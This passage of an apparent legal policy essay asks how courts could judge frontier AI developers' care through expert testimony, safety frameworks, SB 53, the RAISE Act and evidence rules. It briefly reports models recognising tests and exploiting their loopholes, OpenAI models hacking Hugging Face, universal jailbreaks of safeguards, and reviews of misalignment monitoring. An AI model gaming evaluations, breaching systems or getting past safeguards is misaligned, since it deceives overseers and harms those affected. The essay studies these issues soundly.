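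Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For a successor model that September, METR (2026) relied primarily on such background evidence and on information from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

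The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by about a hundred specialists, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. Test results also do not reliably predict how a model will perform after release. Developers acknowledge the problem too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A clean test result is still evidence of care, because the developer looked for the danger, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was absent.

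Safeguards against misuse can be measured more reliably, since testers can attack them and record what happens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this by looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding such jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the effort required varied widely. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

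A court could use a result like that because it is a number that other skilled testers could try to repeat, and it allows a comparison between one company's safeguards and another's. An expert could say that a filter testers bypassed in ten minutes was much weaker than one available at the time. But the hours needed to bypass a filter don't measure how much it reduces the probability of harm, which the Hand test needs. A filter that takes seven hours to bypass might stop nearly every amateur but barely slow down a determined group, so its benefit over a weaker filter depends on how many of each there are. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards as improving but say that skilled attackers can often still get past them.

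Whether a safeguard was working at all is the easiest question to settle. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated systems that detect harmful content. The disclosure led the company to raise its past estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. If someone had used the model to cause harm through such a gap, a court could have asked, without a theory of AI risk, why the company took eleven months to find it.

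All these findings go out of date quickly. According to the same blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had "saturated", meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. The rating for misalignment also rose from "very low" to "low", the blog notes, between the company's first risk report and its second, which covered February to July 2026. A lawsuit could easily take longer than that to reach trial, and an expert witness would then have to reconstruct what the older tests could show.

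### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Experts would have to assess reasoning like that in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which gave several successive reasons for concluding that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic first argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without detection. It also thought it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. If a model did, Anthropic thought it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would still prevent a catastrophe.

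Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to give models the intended aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

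In a lawsuit, the developer could cite this review to show that independent specialists thought the risk was low. A claimant could cite the same specialists' findings that the company's evidence was poor and its monitoring was weaker than it looked.

Whether expert evidence helped the claimant or the developer more would depend on what the law required. An expert opinion that the developer's evidence was "far from adequate" would have been very damaging to the developer under the "reasonable assurance" test in earlier drafts of SB 1047. It would be less damaging in an ordinary negligence case, because a weak argument for safety does not prove that the risk was unreasonable, especially when the reviewers think the risk was low. The claimant would still have to identify a missing precaution, such as better monitoring, that would have prevented the harm.

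The reviewers' reasons matter as much as their conclusion. If the risk was low because the models could not do much harm, the opinion is weak evidence that the safeguards work, and it no longer applies once the company trains a more capable model. A developer could not then rely on it to show that the next release needs no better safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They lacked the access to the company's staff and systems that investigators might get after an accident. Their criticism of the argument is therefore more reliable than their estimate of the risk, because a reader can find a gap in an argument without knowing what the missing evidence would show.

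An earlier METR review was similarly divided. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate. An internal survey about use of the model had too few respondents and questions that weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the company. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A court deciding whether the release had been careful would have to set most of that later evidence aside.

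More access to company data does not necessarily bring agreement. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers in both organisations were very uncertain about what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, so other specialists cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

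### How much protection is enough

Saeri and colleagues also asked their panel to suppose that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against each risk. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to 12%. This is hard to read as an expert estimate of what reasonable safeguards achieve, because the panel had only that short description to go on. Saeri and colleagues kept it brief on purpose, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work or how much those measures would cost.

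The figures are also unsuited to judging a single company because they cover AI worldwide over five years. A defendant would ask how much of the 12% came from its own model. The thresholds differ too, since SB 1047's $500 million for cyberattack damage falls one level below "catastrophic" on the panel's scale. A claimant could use the study to show that experts take such dangers seriously, but not to supply P, the probability of harm, in the Hand formula.

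Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable". This is a reasonable argument for doing more, but it does not determine how much more a particular developer should do. The panel did agree on who should act, giving developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks, where 5 meant "primarily responsible". It reached consensus much less often on actors with a moderate share of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues think this disagreement is largely about values, such as how to weigh direct causes against remote ones, so further data would not resolve it.

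The first International AI Safety Report warned that early precautions based on weak evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53). Experts can estimate how likely each mistake is, but the jury would ordinarily decide which is worse.

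### Who counts as an expert, and who pays them

How much experts agree depends on who is asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* required participants to have taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it professionally for a year. Saeri and colleagues required two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The first survey could therefore include engineers who have never studied the dangers of the models they build, while the second could exclude them and include policy analysts who have never trained a model. For a case about a filter, a court might want experts with a narrower background than either survey required, such as experience attacking filters.

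It is also hard to tell whom the respondents represent. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 invitations, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The rest of the 272 respondents must have come through channels without a known response rate, including a public form on which people nominated themselves. About four-fifths of the sample were from Europe or North America. The panel is large enough to show that concern about these risks is not eccentric, but it cannot show what proportion of the whole profession shares that concern. A lawyer would need that proportion to say that a view was "generally accepted".

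Many of the people who know most about frontier models work, or have worked, for the companies that build them. Schuett and colleagues deliberately included company staff. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may hold positions in organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but they collected answers anonymously and published only group results. This protects a survey reasonably well against any one person's interests, but a court hearing a single witness would have no such protection and would have to ask about that witness's interests.

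Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators are expertise and independence, and it says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR's September evaluation meets the financial criterion in one respect, since METR worked under an unpaid agreement. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review, though it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The terms had improved by November, when Anthropic could redact non-public information but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

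Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are also based. He says financial auditors face stricter rules and would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

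Evaluators' lack of authority is a serious problem for anyone who hopes they will restrain a company, but it matters less in court, where the judge has the authority and the witness only has to be informative. Their social ties to the company do matter in court. METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in its reviews that its arguments were inadequate, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced METR. The ties might still affect how METR resolves a close question, such as whether a risk is low, and a reader of the reviews can't rule that out.

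Experts may also be biased against developers. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, and wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. A developer's lawyer would raise that in cross-examination. Yet a rule that excluded everyone who has worked at a developer, has friends at one or has published an opinion about them would leave few people who understand how these companies test their models. California's legislators encountered the same shortage when they considered requiring annual outside audits in SB 53. The Assembly committee proposed delaying the requirement until 2030 to give what it called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

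## Do developers' safety frameworks amount to an industry custom?

Specialists agree more on which steps a careful developer takes than on how far to take them, so a court might look to what developers do, starting with their safety frameworks. If these frameworks amount to a custom, an expert witness could describe it and a jury could compare the defendant's conduct with it, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

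The evaluator METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one. Twelve is probably enough, because a practice need not be universal to count as custom. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about a tenant cut by a shower door made of ordinary glass, New York's highest court required only that a practice be fairly well defined in the trade, so that the defendant could be expected to know of it. Frontier developers know of each other's frameworks, and Google's cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It is less clear whether the practice is well defined, or whether the companies follow it.

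### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from 17 April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation and the newer document as an application of parts of it. When the 2025 framework came out, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

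The security levels in the table come from RAND, a research organisation. They grade protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by the strength of the attackers it should withstand.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
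| Thresholds | One or two per hazard, described in words | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some hazards | Three tiers for most hazards; manipulation still exploratory |
| Safeguards triggered | For weapons, filters at least as robust as its first ones, access controls and red teaming; for automated research, logging of all critical development work | Safeguards chosen case by case, then tested; a written safety case at critical levels | "Appropriate" measures until the remaining risk is acceptable |
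| Security | Its existing "ASL-3" controls; roughly RAND level 4 recommended industry-wide for more dangerous models | Level 2+ for misuse, 3 for accelerated AI research, 4 for fully automated AI research | Encryption, access controls and monitoring, under general information-security standards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if rivals' risks are a major part of the argument | "The appropriate governance function" | The company, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group |
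| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Where required or appropriate | As available and appropriate |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | No unilateral promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations | Weaker safeguards on similar public models count towards finding a release acceptable | Possible release of a critical-risk model if a rival has released a similar one (2025 framework) |

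Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) published frameworks in 2025. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy. xAI's set numerical limits, under which its model was to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. A court could verify compliance with limits like these more easily than with anything in the table, though the limit on dishonesty is not very demanding.

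### Agreement on steps, disagreement on contents

Google describes the core of such frameworks as identifying dangerous capability levels, testing for them, and preparing safeguards for when a model reaches them, with outside help where appropriate. The other two frameworks have the same parts, partly because they share an origin. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's original proposal. A developer that had set no thresholds would look careless compared with its peers.

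The frameworks' thresholds for biological weapons are also similar in substance. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A model meets OpenAI's second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors". The baselines differ, since OpenAI compares the help with the tools available in 2021 and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Still, a biologist could probably apply all three tests and usually get the same answer.

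The developers agree less on other points. Google and OpenAI set thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy does not, although the company notes that it addresses some risks in other documents. The companies also differ on how large a harm must be to count. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

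For automated AI research, Google's first critical level is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic requires a doubling, which it defines as as much progress in one year as the earlier trend would have produced in two. If the earlier trend was a ninefold improvement a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, the doubled rate is 81-fold a year (nine times nine).

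The frameworks differ most on what a company must do once it crosses a threshold. Anthropic names particular measures for weapons risks and promises not to weaken them. Google names possible measures but mainly promises a process for choosing, testing and reviewing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, so the document wasn't "much of a commitment". Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's".

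The industry custom, if there is one, is a procedure. If a company followed it but installed a filter that turned out to be too weak, a court would find little in the frameworks to measure the filter against.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024. A custom can develop over time, as medical practice does, but an expert witness would have to say which version represented the custom on the day a model was released.

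Some of the changes also made the commitments less definite. According to Anthropic's change log, its first version specified a sixfold safety buffer between tests and required testers to spend 1% of a model's training computation on drawing out its abilities. The October 2024 version replaced these with general requirements, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A non-specialist could have checked the 1% figure, but it takes a specialist to judge whether testers matched the "expected efforts of potential adversaries", as the new version required.

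The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful one would lose its influence. The new version also added public risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

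It also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Under the new approach, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its model is safe. This may well be better safety policy, but it is harder to use in court. A jury can compare a company's controls with a list, but it would need expert help to tell whether an argument is strong.

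Google's changes mostly went the other way. Version 3.1 introduced the lower "tracked" levels and the 2+ security level, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement, but called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026.

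Even a carefully defined threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". On 10 November it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company document dated the day before said Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, because the filing concerned expected progress and the document concerned one model, but a lawyer could use the apparent conflict in cross-examination.

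### Do the companies do what they promise?

A safety framework is poor evidence of custom if its developer ignores it, but there are signs that the frameworks do affect conduct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, and that the rating required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described plans to secure the company's research environments and extend monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It attributed these plans to both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so the threshold was only part of the reason.

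Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of its goals early, on 6 October. It had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters, and the method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. On 19 October, the company reported that it had compared an automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September.

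Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. A claimant suing another developer might cite the pause to prove that waiting is feasible, but one company's pause, now a few days old, does not establish an industry custom.

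Other evidence is less favourable to developers. Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its filters for eleven months while its policy promised robust filters. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI insists the team remains. If outsiders cannot confirm that the team exists, they would probably struggle to judge its work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new risk reports and roadmap but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

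A lawsuit could provide better evidence of whether a developer followed its own safety framework, because a claimant can demand the defendant's internal records before trial. But an industry custom depends on what the whole industry does, and those records would not show whether the defendant's rivals followed their own frameworks.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best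 practices". The developer must comply with its framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's approach is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 as an alternative to SB 1047's original provisions. The state does not decide whether a framework is good enough, so a court enforcing SB 53 can often consider only whether the company did what it promised, without deciding whether it took reasonable care.

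How much that achieves depends on how specific the promise is. Anthropic's policy commits it to showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, which a court could verify quickly. OpenAI's governance framework commits it to "appropriate safety mitigations". To decide whether OpenAI had broken that promise, a court would have to work out what was appropriate, which would take much the same experts and be about as difficult as if the statute had required reasonable care.

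A company can also choose which document binds it. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and reserves the Preparedness Framework for matters that may go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The attorney general therefore may not be able to enforce the documents that specialists discuss most.

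New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states that considered a duty based on reasonableness adopted a duty to publish instead.

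Congress may override both laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, let the federal government block unsafe models, and impose a duty of care on AI companies. In December, Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. A federal duty of care would bring back the question of what counts as reasonable care, which SB 53 mostly avoids, and courts would probably use the published frameworks to help answer it.

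### A framework as evidence for or against its author

SB 53 gives victims no right to sue a developer for violating its safety framework, but they can still sue for negligence and offer the framework as evidence. California courts have long allowed a defendant's own safety rules to be used this way. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car, the state's Supreme Court held that such rules could help show what due care required but were not conclusive.

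A developer that had followed its framework could cite it in its defence, especially if it had dated test results showing that it looked for the danger. If it had broken the framework, the claimant would have unusually good evidence. The claimant would not need an outside expert to argue that a particular test was feasible and worthwhile, because the company had said so itself. The company could reply that it had promised more than ordinary prudence requires. Anthropic could make this argument, because it calls its industry-wide recommendations "ambitious" and its roadmap goals changeable.

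Virginia's courts, by contrast, generally exclude a defendant's private rules from evidence. They reason that admitting them would leave a company worse off in court the more careful its rules were. The worry seems justified for frontier AI, where companies write their own rules and can rewrite them at any time.

### Do NIST guidance and voluntary pledges fix a standard already?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the systemic risks of frontier AI, argues that a court need not wait for a custom to form, because NIST's guidance and the companies' voluntary commitments already establish a standard of practice. The argument has some force, because a developer cannot plead ignorance of guidance it claims to use, and OpenAI lists NIST's risk management framework among the influences on its own framework. It is also hard for a company to argue that a measure it publicly pledged to take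 is unreasonable or impossible.

Companies keep making pledges. On 29 September 2026, six firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering making it binding. An executive order that June had set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a collaboration with participating companies.

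But many firms do not follow the guidance or keep the pledges. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. METR later counted only twelve companies that had published one, so at least four of the sixteen had not. A practice that a quarter of the signatories ignore may still pass as custom, but publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise, and compliance with the rest is likely to be lower. The pledges are also too general to show a jury which internal controls a company needed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

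Pledges and guidance are therefore better evidence of what the industry considers prudent than of what it does. That evidence is still useful under *The T.J. Hooper*, because a claimant may argue that the industry fell short of its own idea of prudence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A claimant could cite that passage, but a defendant would respond that the paper also called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, an "aspirational north star" and expected its best practices to evolve.

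### Defendants who write the custom

Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers, and each knows that its own practice will form a large part of the evidence about what is normal. If two or three of them relax their safeguards, they change the custom by which a court will judge them. A single firm in a trade with thousands of members can do little to change that trade's custom.

Clauses about rivals make it easier for developers to weaken their safeguards. Under its framework, Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, and may accept a release partly because a comparable public model has weaker safeguards. GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

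A respectable argument supports such clauses. Suppose that two developers offer equally capable models, that a filter would cost each of them $20 million, and that criminals will use whichever model lacks one, causing expected harm of $100 million. If only the first developer adds a filter, it prevents no harm, because the criminals switch to the second model. The Hand test, applied to the first developer alone, therefore doesn't require a filter, and the same reasoning excuses the second developer. Yet two filters would cost $40 million together and prevent $100 million of harm.

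A developer takes on much more legal risk by committing to a demanding safeguard than by promising "appropriate" measures, because claimants can measure its conduct against the specific commitment and it may face penalties under SB 53 for falling short. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi charged that Anthropic, by dropping its earlier commitment, broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better on balance for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. Both may be right, and a company's lawyers would conclude that it should have promised less in the first place.

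Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and new recruits tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason, those companies become much more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, though it is consistent with the spread of frameworks from one company to twelve. The frameworks have not become steadily stricter, however, which fits his account less well.

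In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand refused to let tug owners set their own standard by all being lax, and a court could refuse developers in the same way. In the example of the two filters, it could ask what prudence required of the industry as a whole and find both developers careless. The victims might still lose on causation, since each developer would argue that the criminal would otherwise have used the other's model.

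Anthropic has adopted a policy similar to Hand's rule. It promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and if it could match it at comparable or lower cost, though this effort need not include delaying a release. A claimant could argue that any prudent developer would do the same. The most cautious company's practice would then be evidence of what is feasible, even if it was too unusual to be a custom.

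A tug's radio was cheap, but the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 requires about 20% more computing, Constantin reports. A rival that spends $1 billion a year running the systems to be monitored would pay another $200 million. OpenAI's example shows that a developer can bear such a cost and stay in business. To find the rival careless for not adopting the monitoring, a court would also need a witness who could say how much harm it prevents.

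## Would courts admit AI safety experts, and what have the first lawsuits shown?

Before a jury can hear an expert's opinion on how much harm a safeguard prevents, a judge must rule it admissible. Jurors then decide how much weight it deserves. AI safety specialists could probably testify on most subjects, including what other developers do and how well a filter performs in tests. Their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe would be the hardest to get admitted.

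### The federal test

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. In the current version, which Trial Magazine (2025) reprints, a witness may qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so a self-taught specialist in attacking filters would not need a degree. The side calling the witness must also show the judge that it is more likely than not that

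- the witness's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702. The burden already existed, as Cruz (2023) explains in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. But judges had to find it in case law, and many misapplied the rule, according to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*.

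The amendment also reworded the last condition to focus on the expert's opinion, and the drafting committee explained that experts must not claim more than their methods can support. This concern came partly from forensic science. Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for a presidential science council, had asked the committee for standards to keep forensic experts from overstating their findings, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*.

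Judges still rely on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested questions to ask about a scientific method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method can fall short on one of these and still be reliable enough. The Court expected lawyers to challenge "shaky but admissible evidence" through cross-examination and their own witnesses.

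Much of what AI safety specialists know comes from experience rather than controlled experiments. The Supreme Court considered this kind of expertise in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a minivan tyre that blew out, killing a passenger. The family's expert had examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court held that judges must check the reliability of technical and experience-based opinions as well as scientific ones, but may choose which of the *Daubert* questions fit. Experts must be as rigorous in court as specialists in their field are outside it. The Court accepted that experience can support an opinion, but it upheld the exclusion of this one because nothing showed that this expert's method of telling a defect from misuse was reliable.

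A professional red teamer could therefore testify that a company's testers stopped too early if the red teamer could explain how people in the field decide when to stop, since years of experience alone would not be enough.

None of these federal tests requires consensus. Rule 702 does not mention it, and *Daubert* treats general acceptance as one consideration among several. The drafting committee wrote in 2000 that finding one expert reliable does not make an expert who contradicts them unreliable, so a judge may let both testify. AI safety specialists would therefore not be barred from testifying in federal court just because their field is unsettled, as the critics of SB 1047 had good grounds for calling it.

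### The tests in state courts

Many of the lawsuits against AI developers are in state courts, where the tests for admitting experts vary. New York and several other states still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among specialists. *Frye* is the only test under which disagreement in the field could keep a witness out.

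Even so, *Frye* requires that specialists accept the technique, which they may do while disputing what it shows in a given case. Red teaming would probably pass, since nearly every expert in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey endorsed it, but a new method for detecting hidden objectives in a model might not.

California's main test for admitting expert testimony comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants claimed that it lost profits because the university mishandled a clinical trial. Its expert estimated the loss at between $220 million and $1.18 billion, depending on how closely the company would have come to resemble the industry's leaders. The trial judge excluded the estimate as speculative, and the state's Supreme Court agreed. California judges must exclude an opinion if it rests on material that experts cannot reasonably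 use, on reasons that the material does not support, or on speculation, but they may not decide which side is right in a genuine scientific controversy. California also keeps a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques.

Excluding an expert's testimony can end a case before trial. In an opinion on the California Courts website, an appeals court upheld judgment against a hotel guest who had sued over a shower wand. The trial judge had found that the conclusions of the guest's expert were speculative and lacked foundation.

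### What happened in older industries

Courts have long heard experts compare products with technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability". They read the results and found 107 cases that discussed the subject in substance, on products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. They count customs and companies' internal policies as standards, so AI developers' safety frameworks would qualify.

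Hurwitz and Lu say their sample of cases is neither comprehensive nor suitable for detailed statistics. Because they chose cases that discuss standards, the sample cannot show how often standards matter in lawsuits generally. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey and of the chapter on AI from their outline and case summaries, and Hurwitz then revised it. The published text contains at least one error, a footnote citing "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which seems to merge two unrelated cases. The article is a good guide to the arguments that lawyers make about standards, but its descriptions of individual cases need checking against the opinions.

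Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely find that a violation alone establishes liability. They were surprised by how often the parties fought over evidence, disputing whether a standard would help or mislead the jury and whether the expert had applied it properly.

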